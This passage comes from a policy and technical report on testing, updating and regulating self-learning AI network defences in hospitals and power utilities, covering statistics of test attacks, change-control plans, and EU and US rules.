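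The trials must also be independent and represent the attacks that the claim covers. Running one network scan 59 times may amount to little more than a single trial. Suppose a hospital runs 60 attacks, ten of each of six types, and the detector catches them all. For any single type, ten successes support only a claim that the detection rate is at least 74%. For attack types in general, the sample is closer to six than to 60. Six successes would support only a claim that the detector handles at least 61% of types, even if the hospital had drawn the six at random from everything attackers do. In practice, testers choose attacks they know how to stage, which makes the evidence weaker.

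### What a quiet month in shadow mode shows

During a shadow-mode trial, the operator records what the product would have blocked, and staff investigate each proposed block to decide whether it would have been a mistake. The trial is the first stage that tests the product under the site's current conditions.

If the software proposes no wrongful blocks in 30 days, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 0.1 a day, or 36 a year. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of days, and it assumes that wrongful blocks occur independently at a steady rate.

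| Days without a wrongful proposal | Highest yearly rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 36 |
| 90 | 12 |
| 180 | 6 |
| 365 | 3 |

Thirty-six wrongful blocks a year might be tolerable on office laptops but unacceptable on bedside monitors. Showing the rate is below one a year would take about three years of shadow mode at one site. The limit also applies only to the equipment monitored. If the trial covered 500 devices, the same evidence would be consistent with up to 365 wrongful blocks a year across 5,000 similar ones.

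Wrongful blocks occur at an uneven rate and may cluster when a supplier updates its software or staff move a department. A single month may include neither event. The days spent building the first baseline shouldn't count, since the software is still learning then.

Shadow mode also cannot show what happens after a block, because the software never carries the block out. If it really isolated a server, dozens of computers might try to reconnect, and the detector might flag them too.

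### Granting and widening authority

The first live blocks should be few, brief and easy to reverse. A hospital might let the software isolate an office computer for 15 minutes, with a limit of three isolations an hour, and require a person to approve any extension. The operator can then see how long staff take to notice a mistake, whether the computer reconnects properly and how much work the user loses, and use these results to estimate the harm from a wrongful block in the decision rule described earlier.

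The operator can then extend the defence's authority one class of device at a time. Evidence from laptops doesn't carry over to infusion pumps, which have different traffic and fail in different ways, so each class needs its own shadow period and test attacks. A reasonable order might be office laptops, then shared workstations, then servers with a tested standby. Ventilation controllers, monitoring gateways and substation links may never qualify for automatic blocking, and it is acceptable to leave them in approval mode.

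The joint guidance on AI in OT supports this caution. It advises operators to feed the recommendations of passive AI systems into their existing change-management process, and to create points where a person can intervene when AI changes control logic. It also recommends training staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as a second sensor or a voltage reading, and to maintain their manual operating skills. If a utility gives the AI authority to act and then stops practising manual operation, a wrongful block becomes more harmful than it was in the trial.

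### Why good results expire

Strictly, 59 successful trials are evidence only about the version tested. To apply the result after an update, the operator must assume that the new version performs like the old one. That assumption may be reasonable after one day's learning but poor after six months. Adding up trials over a year doesn't solve the problem, because the total estimates the average performance of past versions, and the current version could be much worse.

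The same applies to shadow mode. If the baseline changed daily, 30 quiet days are evidence about 30 slightly different detectors, all of which are now out of date.

A 95% detection rate describes attacks drawn in the same way as the test attacks, but an intruder doesn't choose methods at random. If the detector misses one method in 20, an attacker who finds that method can use it every time, and learning the site's baseline may help the attacker find it. More trials of the other 19 methods wouldn't lower its success rate, so operators should pay particular attention to the attacks their detector misses, even when the overall rate is high.

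Repeating a small set of test attacks after each update is still worthwhile. If a detector's detection rate has fallen to 50%, it has about one chance in 16,000 of catching all the attacks in a set of 14. If the rate has fallen only to 90%, the chance is 23%. A weekly set of this size can therefore reveal a collapse but may miss a gradual decline for several weeks.

Frequent testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. A detector with a true detection rate of just under 95% passes the 59-attack test about 5% of the time. If a vendor submitted a version like that every week for a year, with fresh attacks each time, there would be about a 92% chance of at least one passing. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses a related problem in statistics, seeking guarantees on the rate of false positive findings when an AI analyst judges one study after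 another while its decision procedure keeps changing. The analyst can also defer a study to a human expert. An operator could do the same with updates that have borderline test results, but the theory concerns formal studies with protocols and doesn't guarantee anything about network alarms.

### Separating a changed model from a changed network

When performance changes, the operator needs to know whether the software or the site is responsible. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have proposed a way to tell them apart for medical AI. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, run the old and new versions of a model on both old and new data. If S(model, data) is the performance score, two of their measures are:

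- learning = S(new, new) − S(old, new), the gain from updating the model
- potential = S(old, old) − S(old, new), the loss that would have occurred without an update

The overall change in performance equals learning minus potential. A third measure, retention, is the new model's score on earlier datasets, with less weight on older ones.

Operators can make the same comparison for a security detector by keeping a frozen reference. In this invented example, each model is set to the same false-positive rate and scored by the percentage it detects of the test attacks inserted into two recordings.

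| | March recording | September recording |
|---|---|---|
| March model (frozen reference) | 90% | 70% |
| September model (live) | 60% | 88% |

The full table shows that the network changed a great deal between March and September. Without learning, the detection rate would have fallen by 20 points, but learning recovered 18 of them. An operator that compared only the March and September results would see a fall from 90% to 88% and probably do nothing. It would miss that the live model now catches only 60% of the attacks hidden in March's traffic, which would matter if the hospital's network behaved similarly next March.

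Burgon and colleagues tested their measures on X-ray images, simulating changes in the mix of image sources and repeating each experiment 25 times. When the mix changed gradually, the model adapted and retained its earlier performance. When they froze all but the model's last layer, its measured learning stayed below the measured potential and its performance declined. With faster changes, learning and potential both jumped whenever a new source appeared, and the researchers suggest examining such jumps more closely.

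These experiments support using the method in security only indirectly. Their test sets had equal numbers of patients with and without disease, whereas attacks are rare. They also scored performance by AUC, which did not show the many false alarms in the SWaT tests described earlier, so operators should measure detection and false alarms at the threshold they use. The method also assumes that a model changes in distinct versions, so copies of a continuously updating product must be saved at regular intervals for comparison.

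### Controls on change

The joint guidance recommends both validating models in simulated environments before deployment and continuously updating them with new OT data. A product that changes its live baseline every minute can't satisfy both. One solution is to let a copy learn continuously but release its baseline to the live system once a week, after it has passed a set of test attacks. The operator can then number, compare and restore versions. The drawback is that alarms about a legitimate change may continue for up to a week longer unless somebody approves an early release.

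If testers attack the live network every Monday, a self-learning defence may learn to treat Monday's attack as normal. Testers can avoid this by running the tests on a copy of the baseline or by excluding the test traffic from learning. They should also change some of the attacks each time, because a supplier that knows the attacks can tune the product to pass the test.

When the baseline moves too far from the frozen reference, the reviewer needs a list of planned changes to the site, such as new wards, equipment replacements and software updates. The reviewer can approve the movement if the list explains it. Otherwise, the team should investigate it as a possible intrusion before renewing the reference.

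Rollback means restoring an earlier version. In the Irish health service attack, the intruders were in the network for eight weeks, so a site that keeps only the last four weekly versions might have nothing clean to restore. After restoring an older version, the team also has to run it on the traffic stored while the newer one was running, to look for alarms the newer one failed to raise.

CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the system its own identity so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of staff. For a self-learning defence, each log entry should also include the version number of the baseline in use. Without it, investigators cannot later work out why the software blocked a device in May that it would ignore in June.

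The agencies also ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to add the ways AI can fail to their safety and incident plans. An operator doesn't have to switch off everything at once:

| Warning sign | First step | What remains in place |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline crosses its review limit without an explanation | stop learning | detection with the saved baseline |
| A new version misses too many test attacks | restore the last version that passed | the earlier detector |
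| Wrongful blocks exceed the agreed number | return to approval mode | alarms and human decisions |
| The software crashes or its output makes no sense | bypass it | signatures, fixed firewall rules and manual operation |

Staff should practise the last step, because a fallback can fail too. For example, if the defence software also manages the firewall rules, switching it off may leave its latest blocks in place with no easy way to remove them.

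### The FDA's model of changes approved in advance

The FDA lets a manufacturer change an AI-enabled medical device after authorisation under a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the planned changes and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time, as long as it follows the plan. US, Canadian and British regulators agreed on five guiding principles for such plans, which the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, published as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023).

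The current US guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). According to a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance explains which changes still require a new application. It replaced a December 2024 edition (FDA, 2024), which divides a plan into the same three parts. The last column of the table suggests how a hospital could adapt each part to a self-learning defence.

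| Part of the plan | What the 2024 edition asks for | Possible equivalent for a hospital's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | specific changes, how often they occur, whether they are automatic and whether they differ between sites | the baseline may adjust usual traffic volumes each week, but a person must approve any new type of command to a pump |
| Modification protocol | data, retraining, tests with pass marks set in advance, and update procedures | recorded traffic, test attacks, a maximum false-positive rate and rollback |
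| Impact assessment | benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | whether many small permitted shifts could add up to hide an intruder |

The FDA gives the hypothetical example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the new version must reduce them significantly, and the share of unstable patients it detects must stay within a set margin of the original's. If it meets both requirements, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases the new version. In a second scenario, retraining changes neither the false-alarm rate nor the detection rate, but the software can now also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this ability because the plan doesn't cover it.

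A hospital that adopted the same kind of pass mark would need many test attacks. Suppose the original and updated detectors both catch 95% of attacks, and the hospital will accept a drop of up to five percentage points. If each version faces a separate set of attacks, the hospital needs about 235 per version for an 80% chance of confirming, with 95% confidence, that the drop is within that limit. Running both versions on the same recorded attacks should reduce the number, because the comparison then depends only on the attacks where their results differ.

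If each update were compared only with the one before and could be two percentage points worse, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 95% to 75% without failing a test. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to compare a modified device with both the original and the last modified version. If the new version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version.

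The agency also expects manufacturers to keep test data away from the people and software developing the model. It asks what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting data, and whether the manufacturer has criteria for rolling back an update. All of these are easy to apply to security software.

### Where the analogy fails

The FDA's plan works best for changes that a manufacturer can name and test before release. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which discusses medical AI agents, says that approval "was designed for a frozen artifact". The FDA does cover "continuous learning", in which software changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those changes. But it calls this an evolving area and encourages manufacturers to consult the agency. It also recommends a limited number of specific changes that manufacturers can verify, and letting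 software learn whatever becomes normal is not a specific change.

Local learning also makes validation harder. The FDA allows plans in which devices change differently at each site if the manufacturer explains which local conditions justify this. Local changes are optional for a medical device, but a network baseline is always specific to its site. A vendor can therefore test the learning method but not the hundreds of baselines it will produce. Much of the testing falls to hospitals and utilities, which usually have fewer specialists than a device manufacturer.

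The right answer is also harder to establish in security than in medicine. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer's plan covers retraining software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in the plan. It therefore needs a new application. Clinicians can usually agree on a reference standard before the test. On a network, an uneventful day may mean that there was no attack or that nobody noticed one, so the operator can be sure of the right answer only for attacks it staged itself. Unlike diseases, attackers can also study the detector and change their behaviour to evade it.

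The plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally makes its device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction. A hospital that writes a similar plan for its network defence is usually both the author and the reviewer, and may be tempted to approve an update because the old version raises too many alarms. It could ask an outside tester to keep the test attacks and sign off each major change.

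The FDA's approach doesn't specify the numbers either. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, argues that current guidance doesn't say how to quantify safety over time, although the source it cites for this dates from 2021. The paper proposes continuous limits on measures such as the size of bad outcomes and how well predicted probabilities match events, with closer supervision of systems near a limit. A hospital could use the same idea to decide how often to test its detector, but would still have to choose the limits.

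### A sample assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence and the remaining doubts, so that a reviewer can see where the reasoning is weak. The sketch below is for an invented hospital with 1,200 office computers. The software may isolate one of these computers for 15 minutes without approval, but it may only raise alarms on clinical equipment. It releases a new baseline weekly.

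| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrongly isolates no more than 26 office computers a year | shadow mode used the same settings as live operation | two wrongful proposals in 90 days | no department moved during the trial, and staff may have misjudged some proposals |
| It flags at least 90% of attacks of six listed types within ten minutes | the tests used a copy of the live baseline | 45 of 46 test attacks flagged in time | an intruder may use another method |
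| It cannot isolate clinical equipment | its account has no permission to do so | all 20 attempts from that account failed | the inventory may list a ward computer as an office one |
| Learning does not undo these results | each baseline must pass 14 test attacks and stay near the frozen reference | 13 weekly baselines, of which the hospital rejected one | the tests may miss a small decline or slow poisoning |
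| Staff can reverse a mistake within 15 minutes | the procedure works without the defence software | ten drills, the longest lasting 11 minutes | every drill involved only one computer |

The first two rows follow from the statistics above. Two wrongful proposals in 90 days give an upper limit of about 26 a year, and one miss in 46 attacks supports a detection rate of at least 90%. The case is weakest in the fourth row. The 90 days of shadow mode covered about 13 baselines, but the 46 attacks tested only one baseline, so the hospital relies on 14 test attacks a week to show that those results apply to the version now running.

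The doubt in the third row may matter most to patients. Nurses could be using a computer to check drug doses that the inventory lists as office equipment, and the software would be allowed to isolate it. Walking round the wards to check the inventory would reduce this risk more than further statistical tests would.

The hospital should also decide in advance what would reopen the case. Obvious reasons include a new ward, a major product update, an unexplained shift in the baseline, and six or more wrongful isolations in a month. If the true rate of wrongful isolations were 26 a year, six or more would occur by chance in only about 2% of months.

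### What operators have documented

Most of this section describes recommended practice. CISA and its partners advise operators but don't report how many follow the advice or whether it reduces harm. Their worked assessment is fictional, and the FDA's device examples are hypothetical. But the FDA has reviewed real applications that contain change control plans, so approving changes in advance is already an administrative practice for medical devices.

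The operators' accounts described earlier cover only parts of the sequence. Milton Keynes University Hospital ran a trial on its own network, but the case study mentions no test attacks or count of wrongful blocks. The Dordogne hospitals began in approval mode but widened the software's authority in response to an attack rather than because a trial had met its targets. The two better-documented examples are staged anomalies in NIST's laboratory and a university's read-only AI assistant, and neither involved a self-learning defence at a hospital or utility.

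None of these accounts records how a baseline changed after acceptance, which versions failed a test or how often staff restored an older version. A hospital that already keeps such logs could publish this information, along with how many days its detector ran in shadow mode and how often it wrongly blocked legitimate activity, without disclosing which attacks the detector misses.

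## What laws and standards require

Many hospitals and energy companies have a legal duty to watch for intrusions, or soon will, but the main European and American rules don't specify how many attacks the software must catch or how many false alarms it may raise. The rules also let operators choose the method, whether signatures, a fixed baseline or a self-learning defence. When the defence fails, regulators usually turn first to the operator, because most of these duties fall on the operator rather than the software's supplier.

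### NIS2 in Europe

The NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, is the EU's general cybersecurity law for important services. It covers most energy companies and healthcare providers with at least 50 staff, and some smaller ones. Member states had to write it into national law by October 2024, so the exact duties vary by country. Several states missed the deadline.

The NIS2 directive requires hospitals and energy companies to take security measures proportionate to their risks. Its minimum list includes incident handling, backups, supply-chain security and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. The last item is the closest NIS2 comes to requiring operators to validate a detector, but it does not prescribe a test. The list does not name continuous network monitoring, though operators need to detect incidents in order to handle them. The preamble encourages the use of AI to detect attacks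 but does not require it.

After a significant incident, the operator must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures, and they can be liable for breaches. For large hospitals and energy companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

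A 2024 regulation under NIS2 requires cloud companies, managed security companies and some other digital firms to monitor their own systems in a way that minimises false positives and false negatives. It doesn't cover hospitals or utilities. The requirement would also be hard to enforce, since the regulation doesn't specify how to balance the two kinds of error.

### Which detectors the AI Act treats as high-risk

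The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties, apart from outright bans, on systems it classes as high-risk. One entry on its high-risk list covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but that entry does not include hospitals.

Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components." A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not itself binding.

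A detector that only raises alarms can fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, gives the case of a system that monitors an energy grid's network traffic, alerts security staff and operates independently of the technology that controls the physical grid. These examples are based on draft guidelines, and only the courts can settle what the Act means.

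A detector that can disconnect a substation device is harder to classify, and none of the Commission's examples covers it. A supplier could argue that its only purpose is still cybersecurity. The draft guidelines support this argument by distinguishing a "safety component" from a "cybersecurity component", according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

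The binding text supports the opposing argument. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official version. The definition of a safety component now includes a component whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. A detector that can make disconnections might meet that definition, because a wrongful one could leave a control centre unable to operate its breakers. Such a detector also lacks the independence from physical control that the Commission emphasised in its alert-only example.

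The amendments leave the question open. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation and convenience, but the next paragraph removes that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Neither paragraph mentions cybersecurity, so the legislators may not have meant to override the recital. The case for high-risk status seems strong if a mistaken block could create physical danger, and weak if the device only reports meter readings. A utility should ask the supplier for a written classification before it enables automatic blocking.

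A detector that also predicts equipment faults does not serve cybersecurity alone, so the recital no longer covers it. It is high-risk only if it is also a safety component. The Commission excludes from that category a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. It also excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of impending outages.

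But the Commission classifies two of its other examples differently even though they are almost identical. A system that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it finds them for a human operator to check. The difference seems to be how directly the output feeds into a critical decision, but an operator could use the same alarm either way. A combined detector that recommends a new transformer fan would probably not be high-risk, while one that recommends shutting down the transformer might be.

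The European Commission explains that AI is also high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Many medical devices need one. A detector that a manufacturer builds into an infusion pump could therefore be high-risk if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger patients. Separate software that monitors the pump's traffic from the hospital network is not normally a component of the pump.

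### What high-risk status would add

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, must manage its risks, design it for human oversight and state its accuracy in the instructions. Providers must also limit feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort the data it later learns from, and take measures against data poisoning. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. This exception resembles the FDA's change control plans.

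These requirements do not guarantee a minimum detection rate. For the infrastructure entry, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Because of Recital 55, the Act's rules on poisoning and continued learning will usually not apply to a product that serves only cybersecurity, even though those rules fit self-learning defence very well.

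These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same 2027 date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

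The Act generally exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. An update that a baseline makes to itself probably isn't a design change, since the vendor designed it to do that, but a new learning algorithm might be.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of intrusion detection systems to have the product's own security assessed by an outside body or under a certification scheme. The assessment covers matters such as vulnerabilities and updates, so a product that misses most intruders could still pass. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant cybersecurity conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity conditions.

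### Who pays for harm in Europe

If a defence wrongly isolates a monitor and a patient is injured, the patient may have a claim against the manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove negligence. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

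The directive doesn't cover a hospital's own business losses, such as a day of cancelled operations. The hospital would have to rely on its contract, so the contract should specify who is responsible for a wrongful block.

### Internal monitoring on the US grid

The clearest duty to monitor comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their protected networks as well as at the border. An intruder who has already passed the firewall, or a supplier who misuses a legitimate login, may be visible only in the internal traffic.

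The standard covers organisations such as grid operators, transmission owners and generator owners. It applies only to systems in NERC's "high impact" category and "medium impact" systems that outsiders can reach through a two-way network connection. It exempts utilities without any system in these categories, and nuclear systems that have their own regulators. Many small cooperatives are therefore likely to fall outside it.

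A covered utility has to document and carry out these processes:

- choose data feeds on the basis of risk, and use them to monitor connections, devices and communications
- detect anomalous activity by at least one method
- evaluate what it detects and decide whether to act
- keep data about anomalous activity at least until that work is finished
- protect monitoring data against unauthorised deletion or modification

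CIP-015-1 sets no detection rate, false-positive rate or response time, so a utility with a poor detection method appears to comply, although having no method is a high-severity violation. Acceptable evidence of compliance includes records of detections, configuration settings or a baseline of network communications. In the order that approved the standard, *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), FERC recalls that it originally asked NERC to address the need for each utility to develop a baseline. The final standard lists the baseline only as an example of evidence, so a utility could use fixed rules instead.

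The standard also does not require automatic blocking. NERC's non-binding *Technical Rationale Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* (2025) notes that many current products are designed to monitor passively to avoid disrupting operations.

The duty to protect monitoring data could stop an intruder from editing stored records that a detector will learn from, but it does little against slow poisoning through live traffic. The standard also lets utilities discard data unrelated to anomalies. Doing so saves storage, but the utility loses the ordinary traffic it would need to replay a year's records or recheck a quiet period after a rollback.

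Enforcement has not begun. On 10 August 2026, FERC approved a successor, CIP-015-2, which extends monitoring to systems that control or monitor electronic and physical access, including those outside the protected network. *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026), by Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, sets out the schedule.

| Date | What utilities must monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2028 | protected networks at control centres and their backups, under CIP-015-1 |
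| 1 October 2029 | access-control and access-monitoring systems for those centres, as CIP-015-2 replaces CIP-015-1 |
| 1 October 2030 | remaining medium-impact systems with outside connections, such as those at substations and power plants |
| 1 October 2031 | access-control and access-monitoring systems for those remaining sites |

Texas RE, a regional enforcement body, confirms the 2029 handover.

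FERC (2026) approved another, lighter standard for low-impact systems, CIP-003-11, which requires utilities to detect intrusions into these systems (T&D World, *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*).

NERC can penalise a utility that breaks a standard, even if a vendor's product caused the failure. The legal maximum is more than $1 million per violation per day.

CIP-015 has no rule on retraining. A separate standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to control changes to items such as software versions, patches and open ports. If a utility classes its monitoring system as an asset under CIP-010, a new product version would count as a change. Updating the system's baseline within the same version changes none of those items, so the utility could probably allow it without a review.

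### HIPAA and US hospitals

The HIPAA Security Rule protects electronic health information in the United States. Hospitals must analyse their risks, record activity in systems that hold this information and regularly review the records. They must also evaluate their safeguards periodically and after operational changes that affect security. A major change to a self-learning defence could reasonably trigger such an evaluation, but the rule does not specify a test for detectors. A ventilation controller that holds no patient data may fall outside the rule, even though its failure could close an operating theatre.

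In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much more specific version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Hospitals would have to keep an inventory and a network map, scan for vulnerabilities every six months, run penetration tests every year and test the effectiveness of certain measures at least annually. A penetration test is a staged intrusion, so it could also show whether the defence raises an alarm, if the testers record it. The proposal does not require a particular detection rate.

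This was still a proposal at the start of 2026, and the department's agenda listed May 2026 as the target for a final rule. Such dates are often missed, and the existing rule applies until a new one takes effect, so hospitals should check the Federal Register before budgeting for the change.

The department can fine a hospital that breaks the rule. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so an injured patient would normally have to bring a claim under state law, for example for negligence.

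### When FDA rules reach security software

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. This normally includes a program that analyses heart readings and warns nurses when a patient is deteriorating, but not one that looks only for intruders in the network messages carrying those readings.

FDA rules cover security functions that manufacturers build into devices. Since 2023, applications for new internet-capable devices have had to include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of software components. If a pump contains its own anomaly detector, the manufacturer must address it in the application and can use the FDA's change control plans for later updates.

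The FDA does not review network defence software that a hospital buys separately from its medical devices. The software can affect a patient by cutting off a bedside monitor, but the FDA's jurisdiction depends mainly on intended use, and the vendor intends the software to stop intruders. The hospital therefore has to carry out the safety assessment itself.

### NIST's draft and the missing standards

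NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. It is voluntary and sets no minimum performance for detectors. It could still matter in law, because when US health regulators decide on a penalty, they must consider whether the hospital has followed recognised security practices, including NIST's.

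No established standard covers AI in operational technology (OT). The main family of industrial security standards, IEC 62443, covers operators, integrators and products but has no agreed test for a detector that learns on site. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how any organisation manages AI, so a certificate shows that a vendor has a management process but is little evidence of how its product performs on a substation network. The joint OT guidance from CISA and its partners covers some of what these standards omit, but it is advisory.

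### The duties compared

The AI Act row applies only to high-risk systems, so it excludes most products that serve cybersecurity alone.

| Rule | Duty to monitor | Duty to validate | Later model changes | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | operator, as part of handling incidents | operator assesses whether its measures work | no specific rule | fines for the operator; managers can be liable |
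| AI Act | provider tracks performance after sale; operator monitors use | provider, with no outside test for the infrastructure entry | new assessment after a substantial modification, unless documented in advance | fines for whoever breaks their own duties |
| CIP-015 | utility, on covered networks | none for detection performance | no specific rule | penalties for the utility |
| HIPAA, existing rule | hospital reviews system activity | hospital evaluates its safeguards periodically | evaluation after relevant operational changes | penalties for the hospital; patients may sue under state law |
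| FDA device rules | manufacturer looks for vulnerabilities after sale | manufacturer, usually with FDA review | new application for significant changes, or an authorised change plan | FDA action against the manufacturer |
| NIST draft profile | voluntary | voluntary | voluntary | none of its own |

### Whether the law should require performance tests

The main argument for binding tests is that an operator can now comply with the rules using a detector that hardly works. Most of the detectors that Shi and colleagues examined on SWaT raised many false alarms. A utility whose network detector raised as many could still show an auditor a method, a configuration and a long list of detections. Buyers also have little power to make vendors publish error rates, and a small hospital can't run hundreds of staged attacks. A regulator could require the vendor to test the learning method once, under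 outside supervision, and leave each operator to test only its own baseline.

Opponents can point out that a single required number would mean different things at different sites, and that vendors would tune their products to any published list of attacks. A strict limit on false alarms could lead utilities to raise the alert threshold until the detector found very little. Test results for a self-learning defence would also soon be out of date.

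When FERC proposed extending CIP-015, five trade associations objected that utilities lacked the money, equipment and staff, and that additional tools could produce more false positives and alert fatigue. One of the five was NRECA, the cooperatives' association that developed Essence. FERC ordered the extension anyway but has left utilities free to choose how they identify anomalies.

The objections to a universal pass mark are strong, but they apply much less to a duty to test. A rule could require each operator to set its own alarm budget and detection target, stage an agreed number of attacks after major changes and keep the results. Regulators already suggest parts of this informally. *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, a Texas RE presentation (Georgoulis, 2026), asks utilities to consider how they define "anomalous" and advises them to keep tuning their systems.

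MRO, another regional body, goes further in *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*, which suggests working through real attacks. In the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid, for example, malware tried to send illegitimate commands to field equipment. A utility could check whether its data feeds would reveal such commands coming from a computer that has no reason to send them. Making this exercise compulsory would require few new procedures, since utilities must already keep evidence of compliance with CIP-015 for three years.
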